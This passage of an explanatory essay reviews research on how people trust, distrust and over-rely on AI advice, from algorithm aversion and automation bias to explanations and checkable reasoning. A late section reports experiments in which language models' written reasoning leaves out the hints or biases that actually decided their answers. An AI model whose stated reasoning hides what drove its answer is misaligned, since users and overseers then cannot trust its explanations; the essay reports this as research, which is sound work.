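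This matters for chatbots because people use the same chatbot for tasks it does very well and tasks it does badly. Suppose the man with the blood-pressure tablets has used a chatbot for months to write letters, and can see that they are good. If he ends up 30 points more confident in it than he would be in one that wrote mediocre letters, the headline figures imply that he will start 9 to 13 points more confident when he asks about his tablets. Conversely, a woman who has watched a chatbot get her household accounts wrong may refuse to let it translate a letter, though it might do that well.

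### Belief, self-confidence and the decision to hand over

Expectations matter mainly because they affect what people do. In the experiment, a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy raised people's odds of handing it the next question by about 21%, while a 10-point rise in confidence in their own ability lowered those odds by about 14%. The estimate of the AI's accuracy mattered less for picture questions than for grammar questions, perhaps because people already handed over so many of the picture questions.

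An extra 12 or 13 points of self-confidence would cancel out 10 extra points of belief in the AI, and the margins of error are wide. The difference is therefore smaller than Biswas and colleagues suggest when they call beliefs about accuracy the dominant driver of these decisions. Their results also contradict their introduction, where they write that self-confidence did not predict people's decisions once they took belief into account. Self-confidence had a stronger effect when they included both.

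People therefore seem to compare the AI with themselves, so a small change in belief can reverse a decision. Suppose the radiologist thinks she reads 75% of scans correctly and follows the software because she expects it to be right 80% of the time. If the ten disappointing scans lower her estimate of the software's accuracy to 72.5%, only half as far as they should, she will still switch to her own reading.

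### Leaving the better forecaster

The best-known experiments on this subject seem to show over-reaction rather than conservatism. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to play a business school admissions officer and predict how well past students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Before the paid round, some participants saw 15 of the model's predictions with the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves and saw the true results, some did both and some did neither. Each participant then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay for ten more students.

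In the studies that used this task, people's predictions had 15–29% more error than the model's. In two further studies, where participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, their error was almost twice the model's. On average, every participant would have earned more by choosing the model.

Yet people who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, and this was true even of most groups who had seen it outperform the human. Of the 741 people across five studies who saw both sets of predictions, 83% saw the model do better, and people who saw this were among the least likely to bet on it. Seeing a human's larger mistakes didn't significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human. Dietvorst and colleagues named the reluctance to choose the model *algorithm aversion*.

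Their participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Task | Confidence without seeing either perform: model / human | Confidence after seeing the model perform: model / human |
|---|---|---|
| Students, against one's own predictions | 3.04 / 2.70 | 2.49 / 2.60 |
| Airline passengers, against one's own predictions (larger study) | 3.75 / 2.92 | 3.34 / 2.83 |
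| Students, against another person's predictions | 3.30 / 3.11 | 2.86 / 3.01 |

The fall in confidence may have been reasonable. The model's predictions about students were off by about 23 places out of 100 on average, and anyone who had expected a sophisticated model to do much better was right to think less of it. The mistake was to prefer a human forecaster who was off by about 27. Dietvorst and colleagues didn't measure beliefs against Bayes' rule, so their results don't show that people changed their minds too fast. Participants may have had reasonable doubts about the model but failed to apply the same doubts to themselves.

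Most people who were equally confident in the human and the model as forecasters chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform.

The evidence has some weak points. In one of the two airline studies, people who had seen the model win were not significantly less likely to choose it (p = 0.11). Dietvorst and colleagues had also found weaker results in similar earlier studies, so they repeated that airline study with 1,036 people and found the effect again.

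### Preferring the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from a person across a variety of estimates and forecasts, an effect they called *algorithm appreciation*. Researchers asked to guess the result of one of these experiments predicted the opposite.

The first column of figures above largely reconciles the two findings. Dietvorst's participants who had seen neither forecaster perform also had more confidence in the model than in the human. People seem to start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose some of it when they see mistakes. Logg and colleagues mostly measured that initial opinion, while Dietvorst and colleagues measured how it changed with experience.

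Trust in an algorithm also depends on whose judgment it is compared with. In *Algorithm aversion*, Collins summarizes Logg's finding that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with expertise in forecasting. Professionals who regularly made forecasts used the algorithm's advice less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that more people bet on the model when it competed with a stranger than when it competed with themselves, though this comparison was between two separate studies. An experienced radiologist might therefore undervalue her software for reasons largely unrelated to its mistakes. How each adviser is described may matter too. *Knowing About Knowing* cites research in which the way experimenters presented the human and the algorithm changed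 how competent each seemed, and could produce either aversion to the algorithm or appreciation of it.

Two recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, try to explain the rest of the disagreement. In one, Jackson Lu and seven co-authors propose that people prefer AI only if they consider it more capable than humans and don't think the decision calls for personal treatment. Otherwise, they prefer a human, as Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI*. MIT Sloan reports that more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants fit this pattern. For example, people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating when a painting was made.

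This account can explain why people avoid an algorithm after it makes mistakes, since mistakes make it seem less capable. It also predicts aversion in people who have never seen an AI err, such as a patient who thinks a program will overlook what is unusual about him. A limitation is that coders, not the original participants, rated how capable the AI would seem in each study.

The other meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion among consumers (d = −0.21). With an effect of that size, if one person rates an AI and another rates a human alternative, the human gets the higher rating about 56% of the time. The analysis also concludes that resistance depends heavily on context, is changing quickly, and often results from how researchers study it. A label such as "algorithm aversion" is therefore a poor guide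 to what a particular user will do.

Recent experiments show one way context can matter. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, suspected that people are harsh on anything new, not on algorithms in particular. In their first study, 594 people read about a college that had tested its method of choosing students. Either a human officer or an algorithm had tried to identify the 30 students who would fail to graduate, and had missed 16. Half the participants also read that humans normally did this job, while the other half read that algorithms had done it for ten years and that 85% of the field used them.

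Where humans were the norm, people rated the algorithm's mistakes at 5.01 on a six-point scale of seriousness and concern, and the human's identical mistakes at 4.23. Where algorithms were the norm, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60. The gap shrank by more than half, mostly because people judged the human more harshly. The participants were judging a story and had nothing at stake, so it is uncertain whether people's behavior would change in the same way. If it does, aversion should fade in jobs where AI becomes routine, even if the systems make no fewer mistakes.

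### First impressions and second chances

The order in which an ideal user sees a system's right and wrong answers does not affect her final estimate of its accuracy. If her starting belief is equivalent to having seen eight right answers and two wrong ones, and she then sees nine right and one wrong, she will expect the system to be right 85% of the time, whether the mistake came first or last.

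Along the way, though, the order of right and wrong answers affects her estimate. A mistake on the first answer lowers it from 80% to 73%, while a mistake on the tenth lowers it only from 89% to 85%. If she would stop using any system she expected to be right less than 75% of the time, a mistake on the first answer would make her stop, and she would never see the nine right answers that followed. First impressions can therefore have lasting effects even on someone who weighs evidence perfectly.

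Real people also give evidence more or less weight depending on when it arrives. Biswas and colleagues mention some experiments in which people gave too much weight to the earliest evidence and others in which they gave too much to the latest. They also cite Mahsan Nourani and others, who found that first impressions of an AI system influenced how much people relied on it, and Suzanne Tolmeijer and others, who studied how opinions continue to develop afterwards. A system that starts badly is therefore at a disadvantage, but not always permanently.

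Trust takes longer to regain than to lose, which also follows from the arithmetic. An ideal user who expects 80% accuracy needs to see four right answers in a row to make up for one mistake. If she expects 95%, she needs 19, and if she expects 99%, she needs 99. (With an estimate of *m*, the number is *m* / (1 − *m*), however firmly she holds it.) People who are slow to trust a very accurate system again after a mistake may therefore be responding reasonably. Someone who adjusts her estimate at half the ideal rate loses less trust after a mistake but also regains it more slowly with each right answer.

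Reliance may also recover slowly because people doubt that algorithms learn from their mistakes. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites research that lists this doubt and inflated first expectations as possible causes of the drop in reliance after an error. The doubt is often justified. A junior doctor who misses a tumour will probably look harder next time, while a program that nobody has updated will misread the same scan the same way again. The difference disappears if the company corrects the fault, but users may not hear about the correction.

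People who stop using a system may also never learn that they were wrong to stop. If the radiologist trusts her software too much, she keeps using it and may see its mistakes, but if she turns it off because she trusts it too little, she sees nothing that could change her mind. Biswas and colleagues avoided this problem by showing participants the AI's answer even when they had answered the question themselves. Most people who give up on a chatbot stop reading its answers, so ordinary users probably recover their trust less often than participants in that experiment.

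### When one system's mistakes count against others

Distrust can also spread from one system to another. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson, Sachin and Schecter in which people used several algorithms for different predictions. After one performed badly, they became less willing to use the others, even for unrelated tasks. The researchers attributed this to a loss of confidence in how well people and algorithms work together. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports that Longoni and others found that an AI's failure affected opinions of other AIs more than one person's failure affected opinions of other people. Longoni and others called this *algorithmic transference*.

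Manoli and her co-authors found a similar asymmetry in moral judgments. People who saw one AI do something harmful extended their distrust to AI systems in general, more than people who saw a human do it. The researchers had suggested beforehand that people might find it hard to distinguish one AI from the rest morally. We meet thousands of people and learn early not to judge all waiters by a rude one, but most people have used only a few AI systems and often can't tell how they differ.

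Some of this spread is reasonable. Products with different names may run on the same language model, in which case a serious fault in one is good evidence about the others. Two programs trained on the same hospital's scans may fail on the same kinds of scan. But a film recommender and a scan reader have little in common apart from the label "AI", and a radiologist would be mistaken to trust her software less because a recommender suggested a bad film. Companies often don't say which products share a model, so users can't easily tell how far to extend their distrust.

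### When experience misleads

In their experiment, Biswas and colleagues showed people the correct answer after every round and kept the AI's accuracy constant within each task. They chose this design so they could calculate the ideal response, and they point out that programmers and people who check cited sources often get quick feedback too. Many users of AI advice don't get quick feedback, and experience can then make their expectations less accurate.

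Suppose the man with the blood-pressure tablets asks a chatbot ten questions about his health, follows the advice and never learns whether it was right. He started out expecting 80% of its answers to be right, as if he had already seen eight right answers and two wrong ones. If he counts the ten new answers as right because nothing bad happened, his estimate will rise to 90%, mainly from using the chatbot more. It should stay close to 80%, because bad advice about medicines often does no immediate harm.

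Errors that users can't recognise have a similar effect. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right, and its user notices only a quarter of the mistakes. She counts 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Starting from the same belief, she will end up estimating its accuracy at about 94%, and further use will make her more confident in that estimate. People who know least about a subject are likely to notice the fewest errors, so the users who most need advice may overestimate its accuracy most. A user can also underestimate the chatbot if she has a mistaken opinion and counts the chatbot as wrong whenever it disagrees with her.

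Experience gives a distorted picture of a system's mistakes when some kinds come to light sooner than others. If software raises a false alarm about a scan, the radiologist may find out within weeks, when the biopsy shows nothing. If she and the software both miss a tumour, she may not find out for years. In her first months with the software, she will therefore learn of many of its false alarms but few of the tumours it missed. She could easily conclude that it is too cautious and begin to dismiss its warnings, when its more serious fault is missing tumours. Updating her beliefs faster would not help, because her evidence so far includes too few of the missed tumours.

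A system may change after people have formed their opinion of it. Suppose the radiologist's belief is equivalent to having seen 90 right readings and 10 wrong, and an update then reduces the software's accuracy from 90% to 60%. After 20 scans with the new version, 12 right and 8 wrong, she should expect 85% under the Beta-Binomial rule. If she updates at half the ideal rate, she will still expect 87.5%. Both estimates are too high because the rule assumes that accuracy stays the same, so her long experience with the old version outweighs the new scans. If she had treated the new version as a new system and gone back to a belief equivalent to eight right readings and two wrong, she would now expect 67%, much closer to the true 60%. Giving extra weight to the latest answers, which is a mistake while a system stays the same, would also help her here. But to know when to do either, she needs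 someone to tell her that the software has changed.

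## When people follow wrong advice

A radiologist's software marks a harmless shadow as a probable tumour, and she orders a biopsy she wouldn't otherwise have ordered. On the next scan the software marks nothing, and she misses a tumour she would have noticed reading alone. Both mistakes are examples of the automation bias that the EU's AI Act warns about, in which a system's output replaces a person's own attention or judgement. Psychologists call the first an error of *commission* (acting on a wrong prompt) and the second an error of *omission* (missing something because the system didn't flag it).

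Errors of commission are easier to study than errors of omission, because the person received bad advice that they could have rejected. An observer can identify an error of omission only by knowing what the person would have found alone. Chatbot users can make both kinds of error. If the man with the blood-pressure tablets gets a clear answer about his painkiller that doesn't mention alcohol, he may not think to ask about it.

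Automation bias can do harm even when the system is worth having. Suppose 100 scans each contain a tumour, and the radiologist would find 80 of them alone. Her software flags 90 and misses ten, eight of which she would have found without it. She looks closely at the flagged scans and catches 88 of the 90 tumours, but she has got used to skimming the rest and finds only three of the other ten. Automation bias makes her miss five tumours she would have found alone, but she finds 91 in total instead of 80. An experiment using only the ten scans the software got wrong would not detect this overall improvement.

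Most of the recent experiments study errors of commission, since the AI in them has an answer to every question.

### Answering instead of admitting ignorance

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants tried to answer six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also ask an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers picked details that people rarely mention online, so the model's answers were nearly always made up and wrong.

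In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask it declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers saved from the first. This time, people without AI declined 44% and people who could ask it declined 3%.

The other three experiments also varied whether participants were paid for accuracy. Half of them earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

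| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Declined to answer: without AI / with AI | Answered correctly: without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| Study 3, with reminders of the payment | No | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
| Study 3, with reminders of the payment | Yes | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| Study 4, AI answer shown automatically | No | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
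| Study 4, AI answer shown automatically | Yes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

Across the unpaid groups, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. Extra guessing can't explain the fall, because an extra guess can only add right answers. Some people must have accepted the AI's answer in place of one they knew or could have worked out. In Study 2, the only one that measured confidence, unpaid participants also rated their confidence much higher with AI (75.9 out of 100) than without it (29.6).

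Payment made people more careful. In Study 3, they consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they got more answers right, though still far fewer than people who had no AI. Payment also made people slightly more likely to say "I don't know", by about the same amount with and without AI, although the researchers had predicted a smaller effect with AI. In Study 2, payment had no significant effect on how often people said "I don't know".

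The online participants in Study 3 had a financial reason to care about the colour of a turtle. By the figures in the table, an average paid participant would have lost about 36 cents with AI and about 3 cents without it. The basic fee for taking part was only £0.30, so the AI would have cost them most of that fee. Nobody has tested whether larger stakes, or a threat to their reputation, would make people even more careful.

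The choice of questions is a more serious problem. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, participants' deference can't be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This doesn't follow, because whether delegating is sensible depends on what people can know beforehand. Chatbots usually know a lot about films, and participants had no particular reason to suspect that someone had picked the questions to defeat the AI. When the researchers tried the same questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right.

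When the reward for a right answer equals the penalty for a wrong one, people gain on average by answering whenever their chance of being right is above one half. Paid participants with AI rated their confidence at 73.5. If they meant this as a probability, they were right to answer given that confidence, and their mistake was trusting the AI too much. So the experiments give good evidence that people can't tell when a question is beyond a chatbot's ability, but they don't show that people with AI do worse across the questions they face on a normal day.

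The experiments also can't show that people defer to AI more than they would to a person, because none of them included a human adviser. In IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, which notes that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed, Capraro says participants' behaviour looked "more like outsourcing the judgment altogether" than like getting a second opinion. He contrasts this with research on human advisers, in which people typically move only about a third of the way towards the advice, but a participant choosing between a blue turtle and a green one can't move partway towards the AI's answer.

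### Trick questions and "cognitive surrender"

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people immediately say ten. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles of this kind, where the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. Most participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

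Shaw and Nave wanted to test for *cognitive surrender*, their term for adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, in which someone hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking.

In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, those who had a chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people without a chatbot, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

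The 80% figure overstates the harm the chatbot did. Its wrong answers were ones people tend to give anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Many of those counted as following the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it, but no one recorded their first answers, so we can't tell how many. The drop in correct answers from 46% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

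The same experiment suggests that people advised by a chatbot that was right half the time would solve about 51% of the puzzles (the average of 71% and 31.5%), slightly more than they solved alone. If people followed every chatbot as readily as this one, they would do as well as they did alone even if the chatbot was right only 36% of the time. So a chatbot that is often wrong can still help on average with puzzles that most people get wrong.

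Across Shaw and Nave's three experiments, with 1,372 people, participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong adopted its answer 73% of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time. For each standard deviation of additional trust in AI, participants had about four times the odds of following a wrong answer rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle. The odds were much lower among participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test or liked hard thinking more. When participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle, they rejected a wrong answer and found the right one in 6% of cases.

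In the third experiment, 450 people worked either as before or with immediate feedback and a reward of 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer. People with rewards and feedback rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of the right answers (92% against 88%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Still, they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, while people with the same rewards but no chatbot solved 64%. Shaw and Nave tested rewards and feedback together, so it is unclear which of them helped, and people who ask a chatbot for advice outside the laboratory often get neither.

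"Surrender" describes a mental process, but the experiments mostly recorded what people typed. Shaw and Nave count participants who followed a wrong answer as having surrendered, even if they read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system with a better record can be the best policy, and such a policy sometimes means following advice that turns out to be wrong.

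### Good and bad advice in one experiment

Researchers can answer the complaint about rigged questions by giving some people good advice and others bad advice on the same decision. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg did this in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (2026) with two imaginary index funds, one of which was strictly better than the other. Choosing the worse fund was therefore a mistake whatever a person's taste for risk. The experiment had 3,700 participants, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026).

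An AI chatbot raised the share of people who chose the better of two funds by over 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one. The effect was no smaller when the researchers told people that the chatbot belonged to a bank and that the bank had an interest in the sale. Human advisers paid to persuade also moved people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less.

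Bad advice may have had a larger effect than good advice (30 points against 20) because it had more room to change people's choices, not because people are easier to mislead than to help. If 70% would have chosen the better fund without advice, good advice could raise that figure by at most 30 points, while bad advice could lower it by up to 70. The difference still affects whether a chatbot helps overall. With these figures, it would have to promote the better fund about 60% of the time for its users to do as well as people without one. On Shaw and Nave's puzzles, the break-even point was 36%. People who would do well alone have more to lose from bad advice, so we can't tell from a single experiment how good an AI has to be to be worth consulting.

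The bank result is more worrying than the average effect. People have good reason to discount advice when they learn that the adviser profits from a sale, but these participants apparently didn't. A seller's chatbot may make all its mistakes in the seller's favour, rather than in both directions as an honest one would.

### When the AI agrees

People can also go wrong when they and the AI reach the same answer. In late 2026, MIT researchers described *correlation neglect*, in which people don't realise how much an AI's information overlaps with their own. According to Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026), they may then treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation and count the same evidence twice.

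Suppose the radiologist and her software each classify scans only as "cancer" or "no cancer", and each get 80 of 100 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will on average both be right on 64 scans and both wrong on four, so they will be right 94% of the time when they agree. If they always make the same mistakes, they will agree on every scan and still be right only 80% of the time. In that case the software's agreement gives the radiologist no new information, and she would be overconfident if it made her 94% sure.

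Double counting can also lead the radiologist to the wrong conclusion. A patient's chances of having cancer might be even before anyone looks at the scan. The shadow's smooth outline makes it twice as likely to be harmless, but the patient's medical history, which the software doesn't have, makes cancer three times as likely. If the two clues are independent, together they favour cancer by three to two. The software uses only the outline and reports that the shadow is harmless. If the radiologist counts that report as separate evidence, the balance seems to favour "harmless" by four to three, although she would have got the right answer without the software. This fits the MIT team's finding, reported in Sky News Arabia's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يوافقك.. وقد يزيد ثقتك بقرار خاطئ*, that a person and an AI together can do worse than either would alone if their information overlaps heavily and the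 person ignores this.

Conversation makes the problem worse. People who ask a chatbot about a decision often explain what they think and why, and the reply then draws on their reasons. Even if the chatbot answers sensibly and doesn't flatter them, they may mistake a better-worded version of their own argument for a second opinion.

The usual scores for appropriate reliance don't capture this error because they leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. Evidence that people make the error with AI is also limited. The radiologist in the MIT team's account is hypothetical. The team plans to test its ideas on radiologists later, but so far it has applied them to people's answers to physics and mathematics questions and moral dilemmas. There, AI help improved accuracy overall, and adjusting how far people trusted the AI added another 2.6 percentage points. Although the team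 warns against false confirmation, Infobae reports that participants tended to use the AI too little in cases where it could have helped them.

### Professionals

The volunteers in these experiments were not doing their own jobs. A radiologist knows much more about scans than most people know about turtles in films, and she answers for her mistakes. Both should help her resist bad advice. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in which people made fewer errors of commission when they were accountable for accuracy.

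On the other hand, professionals who use the same system all day for years may lose some of the skill they need to catch its errors. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and others of doctors at several centres who used AI during colonoscopies. It raised the concern that doctors who repeatedly defer to the AI become worse at finding problems without it. Because the study was observational, other changes at those centres might explain some of the result. The result also concerns the doctors' unaided skill, not how often they accept a wrong prompt.

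Some companies use human experts as a selling point. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a paper about a field experiment on investment decisions, gives the example of Vanguard, which distinguishes its advice service from that of a competitor, Wealthfront, by offering clients access to human experts as well as AI-based advice. The expert protects clients from the AI's errors only if she notices them. If she approved wrong recommendations as often as Shaw and Nave's laboratory participants followed wrong answers, four in five of the wrong recommendations would reach the client with her approval. The client would then have more reason to believe them than if they had come from the AI alone.

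### Preferring a person and following the machine

Andreas Kappes and co-authors at City St George's, University of London, tested whether people who dislike AI ignore its advice, which would protect them when the advice is wrong. Their investment experiments, published in November 2026, involved more than 1,250 people. Ракурс's *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, a Ukrainian news report, describes the procedure. Participants first said whether they would rather get advice from a person or an AI. They then made an investment decision with real money at risk, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned person or AI, and could change their decision.

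Most participants preferred a human adviser, but on average they moved as far towards the AI's advice as towards a person's. The design avoids two weaknesses of Marcoccia's experiments, because it includes a human adviser and records what people decided before they saw any advice. In two experiments that Musso and Kappes (2023) presented earlier, 138 and 578 people also played an investment game over 32 and 26 rounds, so this line of research doesn't depend on single decisions. However, the comparison between AI and human advice doesn't measure whether people moved in the right direction.

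In the experiments reported in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025), 1,176 people received investment recommendations from ChatGPT or from a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. Yet when people in one of the experiments could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. The paper attributes this to people being unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. Before seeing any, they have to judge an adviser by reputation. People may also prefer a human for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as wanting someone to complain to.

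MIT Sloan's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* (2025) reports the opposite of what Kappes and his co-authors found. In the 163 studies that Jackson Lu and his co-authors combined, people favoured AI more when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour. One possible reason for the difference is that "behaviour" can include choosing whether to use an AI at all, and people who prefer humans will often choose not to. In Kappes's experiments, participants got the advice whether they wanted it or not.

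The studies also seem to disagree about whether trust matters. Kappes and his co-authors conclude that people take up an AI's suggestions regardless of how much they trust it, while Shaw and Nave found that people with more trust in AI followed more of its wrong answers. But Shaw and Nave asked about trust after the puzzles, so some participants may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the chatbot. Their participants could also leave the chatbot closed if they distrusted it.

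The studies suggest that people's stated views of AI predict whether they will ask for its advice better than they predict how much that advice will sway them. A hospital therefore can't assume that radiologists who call themselves sceptical will catch the software's errors. Distrust protects people at home mainly by keeping them away from chatbots, and it can do that only when they have to ask for an answer. In the last of Marcoccia's experiments, the AI's answer appeared without being requested, as AI answers now do above many search results, and unpaid participants declined to answer only 1% of the questions.

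## What helps people rely on AI to the right degree

Distrusting AI does little to protect people once they see its advice, so researchers have looked for better remedies. *Show me the evidence* (2026) sorts most of these into two groups. The first makes users consider the evidence themselves, for example by asking them to decide before they see the advice. The second helps users understand the system and how reliable it is, through explanations or displays of its confidence.

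To improve people's judgement, a remedy has to change how they treat wrong advice more than how they treat right advice.

### Explanations that persuade

Researchers expected explanations to help because people could recognize a wrong answer by seeing that the reason for it was bad. For example, if software classifies a scan as cancerous but highlights a hospital label in the corner of the image, the radiologist knows to ignore the result.

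Bansal and colleagues tested this idea in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. They got advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some saw only its recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as the words in the review that most influenced it. Each version of each task had about 100 participants. Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the law-test experiment.

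On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence got 89%, and those who also saw an explanation got 88%. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the law test, explanations improved people's accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. The book reviews were a partial exception, because explaining the AI's answer improved people's results by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews and learned to rely on it less.

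They also tried showing people arguments for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. When experts wrote these two-sided explanations for the beer reviews, 70% of the participants who saw them called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but they were no more accurate. A company therefore can't tell whether its explanations improve accuracy by asking customers if they find them useful.

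More detailed advice can have a similar effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, splitting the AI's combined advice into its parts made people less likely to override that advice when it was wrong.

### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps people verify the answer. For example, if an AI says only that a maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze herself or trust the answer, but if the AI also draws the route, she can check whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations don't allow this kind of check. A list of the facts that most influenced a prediction about reoffending shows a judge how the program reached its prediction, but gives her no way to check whether the defendant will reoffend.

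A good explanation makes an AI's answer easier to check or makes the check more likely to catch an error. A heat map on a scan shows the radiologist where to look, but she still has to decide whether the shadow there is a tumour. If a chatbot points a man to the relevant line in the leaflet for his blood-pressure tablets, he can check its answer much more easily.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea with mazes. Participants had to pick the correct exit out of four, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In the first study, half of the 340 participants also saw the AI's route highlighted. The highlighting made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, but on the largest (50 by 50 squares), it reduced how often people accepted wrong answers. When the explanation was a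 list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong answers about as often as with no explanation, presumably because following the list took too much effort.

Errors in these mazes were unusually easy to find because the highlighted route ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. Real systems often make mistakes with no such visible sign. In one version, which only 15 people tried, the route turned blue after crossing the wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. But a program that can recognise an illegal move could have withheld the answer.

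Fok and Weld also list 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, people with an AI and its explanations did not outperform whichever did better alone, the AI or people. In three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. They also did in the remaining five, all of which had explanations that let people verify the answer. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were published, so the theory needs tests on new experiments.

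### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should stop explaining black boxes used for high-stakes decisions and instead build models that people can understand from the start. An explanation simpler than the model it describes will usually be inaccurate somewhere, but a model that is itself a short list of rules needs no separate explanation. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and criticizes most people who use machine learning for never trying to build a readable model of equal accuracy.

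But a readable model doesn't necessarily help the person using it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting what it would do, but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded these participants. Fok and Weld cite this experiment as evidence that even a perfectly accurate account of a model's reasoning may not improve decisions about individual cases.

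Rudin's proposal probably helps people who examine a model before it is used more than people who then rely on it. The doctors who found the rule about asthma and pneumonia had time to read the model's rules and knew enough medicine to see that this one was dangerous. A loan officer with a queue of applicants is less likely to notice a dangerous rule.

### Whether a chatbot's reasoning explains its answer

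Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can test whether that reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects what produced the answer, by adding a detail to the question that shouldn't affect the answer. If the model changes its answer but its reasoning doesn't mention the added detail, the reasoning has left out a cause.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models a few sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%, but their explanations gave other reasons for the choice. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions for models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed a model's answer,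 the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and that of DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

Companies have since replaced these models, and the percentages don't measure how often written reasoning misleads people in ordinary use. A model can use a hint without working anything out, but a hard problem may force it to write down steps that it uses. Still, the results are good evidence that plausible reasoning can omit what decided the answer. If the man with the tablets tells the chatbot he is sure the combination is safe, its reasoning may discuss only kidneys and blood pressure, even if his remark changed its answer.

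### Deciding before seeing the advice

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and compulsory pauses to interrupt hasty judgements, an approach known as *cognitive forcing*. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos adapted it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). One design made people decide before they saw the advice and then let them change their minds. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button.

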